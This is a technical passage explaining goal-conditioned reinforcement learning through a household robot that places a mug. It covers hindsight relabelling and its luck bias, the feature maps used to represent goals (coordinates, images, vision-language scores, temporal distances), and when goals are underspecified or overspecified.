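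Rewriting an objective as a target feature fails for one such as "run fast", because the robot gets more reward the faster it runs and no state counts as finished. If the engineer makes speed a feature and sets a target of 3 metres per second, a robot that could run at 4 has a reason to slow down. The engineer could instead set an impossible target of 100 metres per second and use the dense reward. Below that speed, −|v − 100| equals v − 100, so a faster robot always gets more reward. But 100 then does not work as a target, because the robot never reaches it, a sparse reward would be the same whatever the robot did, and nobody could judge success from the final state.

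So the two forms overlap a good deal, but they differ in the number of definitions. Feature targets share one φ and one D, and each new goal only supplies new values for z. A list of N objectives has N reward functions, which may have nothing in common. One can depend on position, another on speed, and a third on the number of crumbs. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) draws a related distinction by defining a goal as an intended outcome "rather than an external task label". The code for objective 3 is such a label, like "goal 17" earlier.

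### Targets the agent has never trained on

Suppose the robot has practised with a few thousand positions for the mug, and the owner asks for a new one. The new coordinates are a valid input, and because the network has learned to treat nearby positions similarly, the robot has a reasonable chance of success. If the engineer trained it on the five-item list instead, there is no input for a sixth objective. She would have to lengthen the code, write another reward function and continue the training. The robot might already know how to grip and carry, but it would still have to learn what to do when given the new code.

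In the bit-flipping task from the previous section, Andrychowicz and colleagues used hindsight relabelling, which the next part explains, to train an agent that easily reached target rows of up to 50 bits. There are over 10¹⁵ possible 50-bit rows. Even a hundred million attempts of 50 steps each would visit fewer than one in 200,000 of them, so almost every target was new to the agent. The problem is unusually regular, though, because each action affects one bit and the right way to set that bit never depends on the others.

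In less regular problems, a shared feature map makes generalisation possible but does not guarantee it. Akakzia and Sigaud tested their block-stacking agents on arrangements withheld from training, such as a stack and a pyramid together, or stacks higher than any in training. All the agents used the same yes/no features, but the results depended on the network's design. Networks that processed the relations between pairs of blocks did well on new combinations of familiar arrangements. Also updating the network's description of each block helped with pyramids, where one block rests on two others.

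An agent with a list of objectives can still use the same experience to learn about all of them. Matthews and colleagues showed this with Craftax, a video game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and descends through dungeons. They defined 512 goals, such as having five pieces of wood or standing next to a tree. The game generates a new world for every episode, so the agent never sees the same observation twice and a complete state would be useless as a goal. Their network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs a value for each action under each goal, so every step in the game improves the estimates for all 512 goals, as in Kaelbling's table. This slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about one goal at a time. Feeding all the goals one by one into an ordinary goal-conditioned network was 264 times slower than LEO.

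LEO achieved more of the 512 goals on average than networks that take the goal as an input, largely because it made progress on hard ones. It often did worse on easy goals. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, the ordinary network with hindsight relabelling beat it. Matthews and colleagues suspect that LEO has to divide its capacity among all the goals because it isn't given the one the agent is pursuing. Training both types of network side by side gave the best results. For example, the ordinary network never learned to collect a piece of coal when trained alone. In joint training, LEO learned to do it early but not well, and the ordinary network learned from LEO's successes and became better at it than LEO.

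Having four pieces of wood and having five are similar goals, but LEO has separate outputs for them, just as it does for goals about wood and goals about dungeon levels. Matthews and colleagues describe this as a core trade-off. A network that takes the goal as an input can generalise between goals, whereas LEO learns far more from each step but has to treat every goal independently.

### Hindsight relabelling, step by step

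A shared feature map also lets the robot learn from attempts that fail. Suppose its target is (0.40, 0.15, 1.50) on the shelf, but on step 30 it puts the mug down on the counter at (0.90, 0.15, 0.95) and the attempt ends. With a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, it has earned nothing. If its estimates for the shelf are still 0, a Q-learning update leaves them at 0. Hindsight relabelling gets some use out of the attempt as follows:

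1. The training program stores all 30 steps, each with its state, action, next state and target.
2. It applies φ to the final state and makes the result, (0.90, 0.15, 0.95), the substitute target z′.
3. It copies the 30 steps, replaces z with z′ in the copies, and computes their rewards again. The mug ended exactly at z′, so the last step now earns 1.
4. It trains on the original steps and the copies. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the last action under z′ rises from 0 to 0.1, and later updates raise the estimates for the steps before it.

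The robot has learned something about getting a mug to the counter. Since the network generalises between targets, this also helps with the shelf.

The program can change the target after the fact because the same actions would have moved the mug in the same way whatever the target was. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions the agent chose for another purpose, as Q-learning can. The program must also be able to compute R for any target and find a goal that a given state satisfies. With feature targets, φ(s) is always such a goal for state s, since its distance from itself is 0. The owner's list may contain no such goal. For example, a state with the mug on the counter achieves none of her five objectives if the tap is running, the oven is open and the floor is dirty.

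Besides the final state, Andrychowicz and colleagues tried taking the substitute from other states in the same attempt and from states anywhere in training. Picking states that came later in the same attempt worked best, with four or eight relabelled copies of each original step. With more than eight, too little of the data still had the original goals. *GCHR* (2025) writes the candidates for step t as {φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}, the features of every state from that step to the end of the attempt, so the method has changed little since 2017.

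In the original experiment, the simulated arm had to push a box, slide the puck, or lift a box to a target in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. Without relabelling, the agent could not do any of the three tasks. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped somewhat, but only with sliding. With relabelling, the agent did all three almost perfectly, although half of the training episodes for lifting began with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling helped even when every episode had the same target, but the agent learned faster when trained on many targets.

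They also tried simple rewards based on distance, which failed on all three tasks with or without relabelling. Some agents learned not to touch the box, probably because moving it the wrong way reduced their reward. They then ran the lifting policy on a real robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

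The method becomes more useful as φ returns more features. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, point out that in a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of hitting a particular target within a tolerance ε is proportional to εⁿ. If the tolerance covers a tenth of each feature's range, a random final state meets a target with three features about once in a thousand attempts, and one with six features about once in a million. In their tests, ordinary goal-conditioned learning failed with six dimensions.

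Researchers have since extended relabelling to objectives that are not target states. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, to work out which objective an attempt served best. For example, an attempt to run fast that turned out slow but quiet could serve as training for "be quiet". In this framework, ordinary relabelling corresponds to an infinite penalty for ending anywhere but the target, which, according to the paper, is rarely how anyone measures success. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that relabelling each attempt with a few suitable objectives worked better than using many random ones. Relabelling therefore also works with a list of objectives, but the program has to search for one that fits, and the best fit may still be poor. With feature targets, the program only has to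 evaluate φ to find a target that the attempt fully achieved.

### When success was luck

Relabelling can mislead the robot when chance affects the outcome. Suppose φ returns only the surface that the mug is on, and the robot sometimes tosses the mug at the shelf from across the kitchen. Out of 100 tosses with the target "shelf", 40 land on the shelf and 60 on the floor. If the program adds one relabelled copy of each attempt, it adds 40 successes for "shelf", 60 successes for "floor" and no failures. The data for "shelf" then contain 80 successes in 140 records, a success rate of 57% instead of 40%.

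This can change what the robot does. Suppose a toss takes 10 steps, while carrying the mug to the shelf takes 80 and always works. With γ = 0.99, the toss is really worth 0.40 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.36 and carrying is worth 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45. The relabelled data would put the toss at 0.57 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.52, so the robot throws the mug.

Blier and Ollivier proved that relabelling causes no such bias if the environment is deterministic and every target is reachable from every starting state. They also constructed a case in which relabelling fails badly, by adding an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Wherever the agent ends up, relabelling treats the jump as a good way to get there, so the agent learns to jump every time. They compared the error to hindsight bias in people.

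Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call it a survivorship bias, and in their simulations it made agents reckless. A car learned to run a red light, and another agent chose a short route with a 75% chance of being disabled over a longer, safer one with a higher expected reward. Their proposed correction gives each copied step a weight that depends on how much the step raised the chance of reaching the substitute target. In the relabelled copies for "shelf", all the throws are good instead of 40%, so good throws are 2.5 times too common and should count for less. With the correction, a simulated robot that threw a ball in unpredictable wind hit its target 75% of the time instead of 55%. A real wheeled robot reached six of ten goals instead of four when an obstacle could block the short route, but there were too few trials to conclude much. The correction needs about 2.5 times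 as many network evaluations, and its proof assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about the state.

If φ returns exact coordinates, a substitute target almost never matches one the agent was pursuing. Schramm and colleagues prove that the correct values for the pursued targets are then unbiased. But a neural network generalises from nearby targets, including the substitutes. This helps the robot with new targets, though it also spreads error from the substitutes, so the network's estimates can still be too optimistic.

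The bias arises because the outcome determines which target a copy gets. LEO avoids this bias by training every step on every goal in its list. For "shelf", it would count all 60 failed tosses as failures.

### What a shared definition costs the person who specifies goals

Someone must first choose φ and D. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this as the main challenge of goal-conditioned learning, because defining the space of goals and the distance often requires knowledge of the particular task. An error in either one affects every goal. For example, a camera that places every mug five centimetres too far to the left affects the goals at all 750,000 grid points. In a list of objectives, a mistake in the reward function for sweeping the floor does not affect the owner's other four objectives, although a faulty camera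 would still affect any that rely on it.

Separate definitions are not necessarily more reliable, however. If the engineer gets 2% of her definitions wrong, then on average 2% of the goals are wrong with either approach. With a shared definition, there is a 98% chance that all the goals are right and a 2% chance that they are all wrong. With 500 separate reward functions, about ten are wrong, and the chance that all are right is roughly 1 in 24,000. A shared definition is also easier to check and correct, because an attempt at any target can reveal the mistake and the engineer only has to fix it once.

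A more serious problem is that the space contains goals nobody intended. According to Colas and colleagues, most designers set boundaries and treat every point within them as a valid goal. In a box the size of the kitchen, these points include the inside of a wall, the inside of a hot oven, and the air two metres above a tiled floor. The robot can reject a request for objective 7 from a list of five, but if the owner types a coordinate as 0.51 instead of 0.15, the result is still a valid target, which may lie just beyond the edge of the shelf.

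Some of these targets are impossible to reach. With a dense reward, the robot still gets the mug as close as it can, perhaps by pressing it against the wall. With a sparse reward, every policy earns the same, so knocking over the glasses scores no worse than waiting quietly. The robot's behaviour then depends on how the network happens to generalise from targets it can reach.

Designers can try to keep such targets out of training, as Akakzia and Sigaud did with their yes/no features. When the goals were exact block positions, they built in the knowledge that blocks could form stacks and generated target positions accordingly. Even then, the agents learned only with a curriculum that adjusted the height of the stacks to their progress. Targets that an agent reaches only by luck are harder to screen out. Colas and colleagues warn that, because the agent sometimes succeeds, it may mistake them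 for goals of medium difficulty and keep practising without improving. They suggest measuring whether the agent improves at a goal, not just how often it succeeds.

The owner can also review every objective on a short list. She can have somebody explain each of the five reward functions, and she can watch the robot attempt each objective. But watching it try all 750,000 grid points would take 17 months without a break at one minute per attempt, so she has to rely on a sample, which may not include the oven.

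Defenders of feature targets can reply that a list fails whenever the wanted outcome is not on it. If the owner wants the mug on the windowsill and none of her five carefully reviewed objectives covers that, she has to wait for a sixth or settle for the nearest thing on the list. She does know that the windowsill is missing, whereas nothing alerts her to a badly placed target. Adding objectives would leave fewer gaps but eventually make the list too long to review.

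For a household robot, it seems sensible to combine the two approaches. The engineer can train the robot on the whole space of targets, with relabelling, and then let the owner choose only from approved targets, such as twenty named places for the mug. This prevents the owner from choosing the oven or mistyping a coordinate, and the robot keeps most of what it gains from a shared definition. Adding the windowsill requires only three numbers and a test. The combination does not protect the owner against an error in φ.

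## Where the features come from

Even when an owner picks from twenty approved places for the mug, the robot still relies on φ to locate the mug. An engineer can choose the features by hand, or a network can learn them from images or from records of the robot's movements. This choice determines which differences between states the robot treats as large, which it treats as small, and which it can't detect.

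Suppose the target is a kitchen with the mug on the shelf, undamaged, its handle pointing right and the light off. The table lists four kitchens that each differ from the target in one way, with their distances from it under three feature maps. The pixel distances are based on the robot's photograph, which is 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The mug covers 20 by 20 of these pixels and differs from the background by 0.5. The step counts are invented but plausible.

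| Difference from the target | Distance in position | Distance in pixels | Steps to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug 4 cm too far left (10 pixels) | 4 cm | 10 | 6 |
| Handle points left (80 pixels change by 0.5) | 0 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Light on (every pixel 0.15 brighter) | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Hairline crack (10 pixels change by 0.5) | 0 | 1.6 | No number is enough |

### Coordinates chosen by an engineer

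If φ returns only the mug's position, three of the four differences disappear. *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term *context* for the part of the state that the goal leaves out. In its tasks, a simulated arm or hand moves an object. The goal specifies the object's position and orientation, and everything else is context.

Engineers can adjust such features finely. In the full versions of the hand tasks in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a block or an egg must be within 1 cm of its target position and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of its target rotation. A pen only has to be within 5 cm, and its rotation about one axis is ignored, presumably because a pen looks the same when it rolls. Ignoring that rotation would also suit a tumbler, but the owner of a mug could then no longer ask for the handle to point right.

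Even for a single task, engineers may weigh position against angle in more than one way. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a robotic claw moves and turns a three-pronged object. The final error is the distance from the target position divided by 0.25 m, plus the angle error divided by π, so one centimetre counts the same as 7.2 degrees. For the same task, the paper also defines a reward that takes the logarithm of each error and gives position twice the weight, so halving the position error raises the reward as much as quartering the angle error. Neither weighting is wrong, but a robot can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

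Anyone who reads a hand-written φ can see what it leaves out, but something has to measure the features, and most kitchens have no better sensors than cameras.

### Goal images compared by their pixels

If the robot has a camera, its owner could show it a photograph of the kitchen as she wants it. φ then returns the whole image, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel brightness. Nair, Pong and colleagues reject this distance as a reward in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) because similar arrangements of objects can have extremely different pixel values.

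In the table, switching on the light changes every pixel slightly, for a total distance of 15. A mug in the wrong place changes at most 800 pixels, the 400 it should cover and the 400 it covers instead, for a distance of about 14. A perfectly placed mug in a bright kitchen therefore counts as further from the goal than a badly placed mug in a dark one. The distance also stays at about 14 however far the mug is from its target, as long as it is in the picture and doesn't overlap the target, so the reward gives the robot no guidance on which way to move it. The crack barely changes the distance, and damage on the far side of the mug doesn't change it at all.

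An engineer can use a photograph to show an agent its goal without using pixel distance to measure success. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), the goal image for one task shows a block where it should be and the robot's arm in a random pose. The agent gets its reward when the block is close enough to its target position, wherever the arm is. The reward therefore depends on hand-chosen coordinates, and the image is used only to communicate the goal. This works in a simulator, where the position of every block is available to the program.

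### Images encoded by a generative model

Nair and colleagues wanted to do without such measurements. Their method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), has a network learn the features from images:

1. The robot moves around at random and records what its camera sees.
2. A *variational autoencoder* learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the image from the list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also keeps the lists close to a bell-shaped distribution.
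3. The robot practises. It draws a random list from this distribution as its goal, an "imagined" image, and receives minus the straight-line distance between the list for its current image and the goal list as its reward.
4. The owner supplies a photograph, the network compresses it, and the robot tries to match the result.

Plain distance worked better than weighting each number in the list by how precisely the network had estimated it. Distances computed with an ordinary autoencoder, which doesn't keep its lists close to a known distribution, often failed to produce meaningful behaviour.

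The differences this distance magnifies depend on the training images. The network has only a few numbers for each image, so it reconstructs the images best when those numbers capture whatever changes many pixels from one image to the next. If the lighting never changed during recording, encoding it would not improve the reconstruction, and the network's response to a bright kitchen is unpredictable. If the arm moved constantly and the mug hardly ever, the numbers will probably describe the arm well and the mug poorly. Nair and colleagues noticed that as the robot improves, it also reaches states unlike any in the original recordings. The network may encode these states arbitrarily, so they keep training it on new images. A hairline crack would probably be lost in any case, since it hardly affects the reconstruction.

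*Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) reports that autoencoders of this kind are insufficient for scenes with several objects, because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of objects. The paper instead uses a model that describes each object separately, which brings φ closer to the list of positions an engineer would have written.

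### Text scored by a vision-language model

The owner may find it easier to describe what she wants than to photograph it. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learn from captioned pictures to turn images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). If u encodes "a mug on a shelf" and v encodes the current camera image, the cosine can serve as a dense reward.

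Such a score depends mostly on the kinds of differences people mention in captions. The sentence fits a bright kitchen about as well as a dark one, which suits an owner who doesn't care about the light. It also fits a mug that is 4 cm too far left, turned the wrong way, or cracked. She could add these details to the sentence, but captions rarely give positions in centimetres, so we have little reason to expect the score to respond to them reliably.

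*Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) builds on RIG and turns the instruction into an imagined visual goal. The network has to make up details that the instruction leaves out, such as the position of a mug's handle, and the robot may lose reward for departing from them.

### Distance measured in steps

The features so far describe what a kitchen looks like or where things are in it. Researchers can also train features on how the robot gets from one state to another. The last column of the table gives the temporal distance, which Kaelbling's agent learned and which *GTRL* (2026) writes as d*(s, g). If nothing is random and the agent gets a single reward of 1 on arrival, the optimal value is V*(s, g) = γ^d*(s, g). With γ = 0.99, the kitchen with the light on has a value of 0.97, and the one with the handle the wrong way has a value of 0.89.

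Temporal distance is a *quasimetric*. According to *NFTR* (2026), this means that the distance from a state to itself is 0, the distance to any other state is positive, and going through a third state is never shorter than going directly. Unlike ordinary distance, it may depend on direction. The robot can knock the mug off the shelf in one step but may need twenty to put it back, and it can crack the mug but never repair it.

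This measure gives more weight to features that are harder for the robot to change. The handle counts four times as much as the light because the robot has to put the mug down and grip it again. But a feature that is easy to change can still be important. A running tap that floods the kitchen may be two steps from the target, closer than a mug with its handle the wrong way. Once the mug has a crack, every state is infinitely far from the target, so the measure no longer distinguishes between leaving the mug on the shelf and dropping it on the floor.

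*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) learns these distances from recorded attempts by training a network whose outputs always obey the quasimetric rules. Training pushes every state and goal as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step no greater than the step's actual length. The paper compares this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them is the length of that chain.

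Contrastive learning uses future occupancy, the probability of visiting a state later, with more distant visits given less weight. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one network encodes a state and an action as a list of numbers and another encodes a goal. Training pushes the product of the two lists up for goals that came later in the same attempt and down for goals drawn at random. After ideal training, the exponential of the product is p(g | s, a)/p(g), which is how many times more likely the goal is after this action than in general. If the mug is on the shelf for 30% of the future after a good grip and 10% overall, the ratio is 3. Because these probabilities come from recorded behaviour, a shelf within easy reach will seem remote if the robot rarely went there.

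Learned values are least accurate for distant goals. With γ = 0.99, states 500 and 525 steps from the goal differ in value by only 0.0015. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that this difference can be smaller than the network's error. Treating 25 steps as one raises the difference to about 0.008 but makes it impossible to tell a state 3 steps away from one 20 steps away. They train one network on several step sizes, with the step size as an input. Its success rate, averaged over all tasks in OGBench, a benchmark of simulated navigation and manipulation, was 7 percentage points higher than that of the best method with a fixed step size.

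### Dual goal representations

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal entirely by how far away it is. The representation of g is the function that takes any state s and returns d*(s, g). With finitely many states s₁, …, s_K, this is a list:

[d*(s₁, g), d*(s₂, g), …, d*(s_K, g)]

Suppose the kitchen has only four states, with the mug on the table, on the counter, in the sink or on the shelf. If the robot needs 12, 8, 15 and 0 steps respectively to move the mug to the shelf, the goal "shelf" is represented as (12, 8, 15, 0). "Sink" might be (9, 5, 0, 10). Neither list includes information about what a shelf or a sink looks like.

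Park and colleagues prove that such a list is *sufficient*, meaning that some policy that receives only the current state and the list achieves the optimal value from every state for every goal. This is because the list determines V*(s, g) for every state, and the best action is the one that leads, on average, to the states with the highest value. From the table, the robot should take a step after which 11 steps remain.

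They also prove that two observations of the same underlying state get the same representation, so random flicker in the camera image does not affect it. The proof assumes that the agent can always tell from an observation which underlying state it is in. A light that the robot can switch on and off does affect the representation, because whether the light is on changes the number of steps to the goal.

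In practice there are too many states for a complete list, and nobody knows the exact distances. Park and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate a transformed temporal distance as the product of two short lists of numbers, one for the state and one for the goal. They give the goal's list to a separately trained policy. The reward still depends on whether the agent reaches the goal, so in terms of (z, R), this method changes z but not R.

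One test of the idea used exact distances in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches its own colour and those of its neighbours. Each configuration became a list of its distances from 64 random ones. Agents given these lists learned faster and solved more puzzles than agents given the original configurations, although both forms contain the same information. On 13 OGBench tasks without images, agents with a learned version of the representation averaged 41% success, against 34% for agents given the unprocessed goal state. Success rose most on moving a single cube, from 52% to 89%, but fell from 47% to 31% on dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot. On two puzzles with camera images, it fell from 22% and 65% to zero. Agents without the new representation also scored zero when the network had to process the goal image separately from the current one, so this separation is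 probably the cause.

### Reaching a state and knowing what mattered about it

Suppose two people give a robot the same goal state g, a photograph of a kitchen with the mug on the shelf and the tap running. One wants the mug on the shelf and didn't notice the tap. The other wants the sink to fill and doesn't care where the mug is. Any representation computed from g alone, including the exact dual one, is the same for both, so the robot can't treat the two requests differently, however well it is trained.

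The sufficiency theorem still holds here. It guarantees that a robot could reach g as quickly as possible, which includes turning on the tap. When Park and colleagues say a representation should discard irrelevant information, they mean information irrelevant to reaching g. The tap is relevant to reaching g, even though the person never noticed it.

In *DAGR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a problem that sounds similar. A representation computed from the goal alone can't indicate which parts of the goal still need action, since that depends on the current state. They add a module that compares the two, which improved navigation on nearly every task but gave mixed results elsewhere. When they removed individual components, the explicit measure of difference, for which the method is named, turned out to contribute little. Even a perfect comparison would show only that the tap is off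 in the kitchen and on in the photograph, not whether anyone wants it on.

Information about which features matter to a goal has to come from outside the state. A mask or a sentence can supply it for one goal. Hand-chosen coordinates supply it for all goals, because the engineer has assumed that no goal will involve the features left out, such as the state of a tap.

### Conflicting results from 2026

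Researchers disagree about how much the representation of the goal matters, even when the agent only has to reach a given state. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, using OGBench mazes in which they could compute exact shortest paths. They replaced the learned dual representation with the exact one and changed nothing else.

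With one learning algorithm, agents using the exact representation averaged 48% success over five tasks, against 51% with the learned one. Of nine comparisons across two algorithms, six showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact representation and one favoured the learned one. Another test represented each cell of the maze by a random list of numbers that contained no information about distance. In a large maze, a simulated four-legged robot succeeded 32% of the time with random lists, 30% with exact distances and 32% with learned ones. For these agents, the goal's representation seems to have worked much like an arbitrary label such as "goal 17". The missing distance information presumably did little harm because the recorded data covered the maze well enough that few goals were truly new.

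Adding the same kind of random list to the description of the agent's current state more than doubled its success rate. Sakib and colleagues then added sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates to its input, which requires no map of the maze. In the same maze, the success rate rose from 32% to 84%.

This experiment isolates the content of the goal representation, which few earlier comparisons did. But the result is limited to mazes with known coordinates, and the position features did not help in the simplest mazes. The result also depends on how the network combines its inputs. With an attention mechanism that let both the policy and the value function select parts of the goal's list, exact distances raised success from 30% to 63%, while the learned representation gained only 4 points. So better information about the goal can help, at least when the network can use it. The learned representation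 also added 13 points on top of the position features.

In May, Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) had reported an apparently opposite result in *MSPR*. They trained an encoder to predict the next state, the return, and the recorded action and next state on the way to a goal. Their agent averaged 67% on 12 OGBench tasks without images, compared with 47% for an agent with dual goal representations.

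The 20-point difference is between two agents that also use different learning algorithms. A fairer comparison is with the same algorithm without the new encoder, which scored 46%, so the gain does seem to come from the encoder. But the encoder processes both the current state and the goal, so the gain could come entirely from a better description of the state, as Sakib and colleagues' results would suggest. Giving the agent random goal lists while keeping its description of the state would help to test this explanation.

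The results also varied widely between tasks. On two Lights Out puzzles, the new agent scored 98% and 93%, against 5% and 14% for the dual representation. Its average lead over the other ten tasks was about 7 points. It did much worse than the dual representation at moving two cubes (13% against 57%) and at rearranging everyday objects (45% against 91%).

Korniak and colleagues' results also suggest that the goal isn't the only bottleneck. They gave the contrastive network three consecutive actions instead of one and left the goal input unchanged. Average success on OGBench manipulation tasks rose by 31.7% relative to the original method, mostly on noisy data and on the task of rearranging objects.

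### When the goal determines the features

All these methods fix φ, or at least how to learn it, before the owner says what she wants. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, argue for the reverse order. They write that we sort the objects around us by whether they are edible when we are hungry, and by whether they can produce heat when we are cold. A mug of hot tea and a mug of cold tea are much the same to someone who is thirsty but very different to someone with cold hands.

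Amir and colleagues define an *experience* as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences. Each goal sorts all possible distributions into groups of equally desirable ones, which they call *telic states*, from the Greek for "purpose". The same experience can belong to different telic states under different goals. Rolf and Asada also use equivalent states, defining a goal as a set of them, but they start from a given description of the world, whereas Amir and colleagues derive the states from the goal.

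They illustrated this with rats that smelled an odour, chose between two wells and received sugar water. Each rat's goal was a weighted sum of preferences for more liquid, a shorter delay and the right-hand well. Weights fitted to the rats' behaviour favoured large amounts and short delays significantly more than weights fitted to simulated random choices. This shows one can infer a goal of this form from behaviour. The example hardly tests whether goals create the states, because the researchers chose the three preferences themselves.

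A goal cannot depend on a difference between states that φ leaves out, so an engineer who fixes φ in advance is guessing which differences will matter for every future goal.

The engineer could hedge by including everything the sensors record. Few goals would then be impossible to express, but the owner would have to specify hundreds of values or say which ones she doesn't care about. The robot could instead choose φ separately for each goal, which would keep the description short. But it would need to know what matters to her before choosing the features, and the target was supposed to provide that information.

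Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their approach takes the possible observations and actions as given. If the robot has no way to sense temperature, hot and cold tea produce the same observations, so no φ can distinguish them, even one chosen after the owner has asked for hot tea.

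## Goals that say too little or too much

Even if φ includes every feature that matters, the owner has to decide which ones to mention. If she mentions too few, the robot can meet her goal in ways she dislikes. If she mentions too many, it may waste effort on details she doesn't care about, or fail because of them.

### Two definitions, applied to the mug

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, define both errors for settings in which nothing is random. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, as in classical planning, and an optimal plan is a shortest sequence of actions that makes them true. Carrying out a plan produces a *trace*, the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through. The person has one target trace in mind, and her goal is correct if some optimal plan produces it. They define the two errors as follows:

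- A goal is *underspecified* if another optimal plan produces a different trace.
- A goal is *overspecified* if it is not underspecified, but a correct goal with fewer facts would also single out the target trace.

Suppose the mug is on the table with its handle pointing left, and the tap is off. The robot can pick up the mug and set it down on the table or the shelf, with the handle pointing either way. The owner wants the robot to put the mug on the shelf with the handle pointing right.

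| Goal | Optimal plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the shelf | 2 | Correct but underspecified |
| On the shelf, handle right | 1 | Correct and as short as possible |
| On the shelf, handle right, tap off | 1 | Correct but overspecified |
| On the shelf, in the gripper | 0 | Wrong, because both can't be true at once |

Rani and colleagues warn that underspecification can lead to unexpected behaviour and that overspecification can rule out creative solutions. The second warning applies to overspecification in a looser sense than the one they define, when a goal requires something the person doesn't care about. Under their definition, an overspecified goal produces exactly the same trace as the shorter goal, so adding "tap off" only gives this owner more to write.

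Extra facts can also do harm when an engineer turns the goal into a reward. Rani and colleagues propose giving points for each goal fact that is true when the robot ends the task. Their formula adds up the points fact by fact, although they claim that the robot earns points only if the whole goal is satisfied. If the goal is "on the shelf, tap off" and the tap is already off, the robot gets half the points for quitting immediately. With γ = 0.99, quitting is better if putting the mug on the shelf takes 69 steps or more.

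### When nobody minds which way the handle points

Suppose the owner doesn't care about the handle. "On the shelf" is exactly what she wants, but it counts as underspecified because it allows two traces. "On the shelf, handle right" counts as faultless under the same definitions, even though it includes a detail she doesn't care about. If she also wants the light off, the robot can switch it off before or after moving the mug. Both orders lead to the same final state, but they are different traces, so any goal that describes only the final state is underspecified.

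A single target trace is convenient in an experiment because researchers need a right answer to compare with what people write. A set of acceptable outcomes seems to suit everyday requests better. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) defines a task's goal state as a subset of the values the environment can take, and argues that representing it only as fixed values "does not model reality". *Expectation Alignment* (2024) also lets users start with a set of outcomes or behaviours.

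Given such a set, we could call a goal underspecified if an optimal plan can end outside the set, and overspecified if the goal excludes an outcome inside it. If the owner only wants the mug on the shelf, the goal "on the shelf" has neither fault. If she also needs the mug upright but doesn't care which way the handle points, "on the shelf, handle right" has both faults, because it restricts the handle and doesn't require the mug to be upright.

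But a set of acceptable outcomes can be hard to convey to the robot. Suppose the owner has two mugs and wants their handles to point the same way, whichever way that is. A masked target fixes or frees each feature separately, so it can require both handles to point right, or leave both free, but it can't require them to match unless φ includes a feature for whether they match.

Rewards have a similar limitation. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies and proves that, for some sets, no reward that depends only on the current step can make all of those policies optimal and every other policy worse. For example, suppose the robot places the two mugs one after the other, and its description of the state when it places the second doesn't include which way the first one points. The reward for each placement then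 depends on that placement alone. The total for left-left plus the total for right-right must therefore equal the total for left-right plus the total for right-left, so the two matching arrangements can't both score higher than the two mixed ones.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward exactly when each state has its own list of allowed actions and the set consists of every policy that always chooses from these lists. Allowing both left and right for each mug therefore also allows the mixed arrangements.

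Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. If the owner objects only to both handles pointing left, the engineer can subtract one point for each handle that points left. The three acceptable arrangements then score 0 or −1, and the unacceptable one scores −2. The weaker requirement doesn't help if the handles must match, because the two matching arrangements still have the same combined score as the two mismatched ones.

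They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but someone has to list the acceptable policies first. Most of their tests had four states and three actions, which allows only 3⁴ = 81 policies, whereas in a kitchen there are far too many to list. A set of acceptable outcomes is therefore more useful for judging a goal than for writing one.

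Whether a goal is underspecified also depends on what the robot can do. *Goal Alignment* (2023) points out that the user's beliefs about the agent may be wrong, so the behaviour she expects from a goal can differ drastically from what the agent does. If the owner wrongly believes the robot always puts mugs down with the handle pointing right, "on the shelf" seems to her to allow only one plan, and she has no reason to specify the handle's direction.

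### What photographs add and short lists leave out

A photograph of the finished kitchen includes many details the owner never chose, such as the light, the position of the robot's arm and where the other dishes are. If the robot has to match the whole photograph, it may turn the mug around and switch off the light, even though she cares about neither. In the earlier example, turning the mug took 12 steps and switching off the light took 3. If she took the picture in the evening and the robot works in the morning, it can't match the daylight in the picture.

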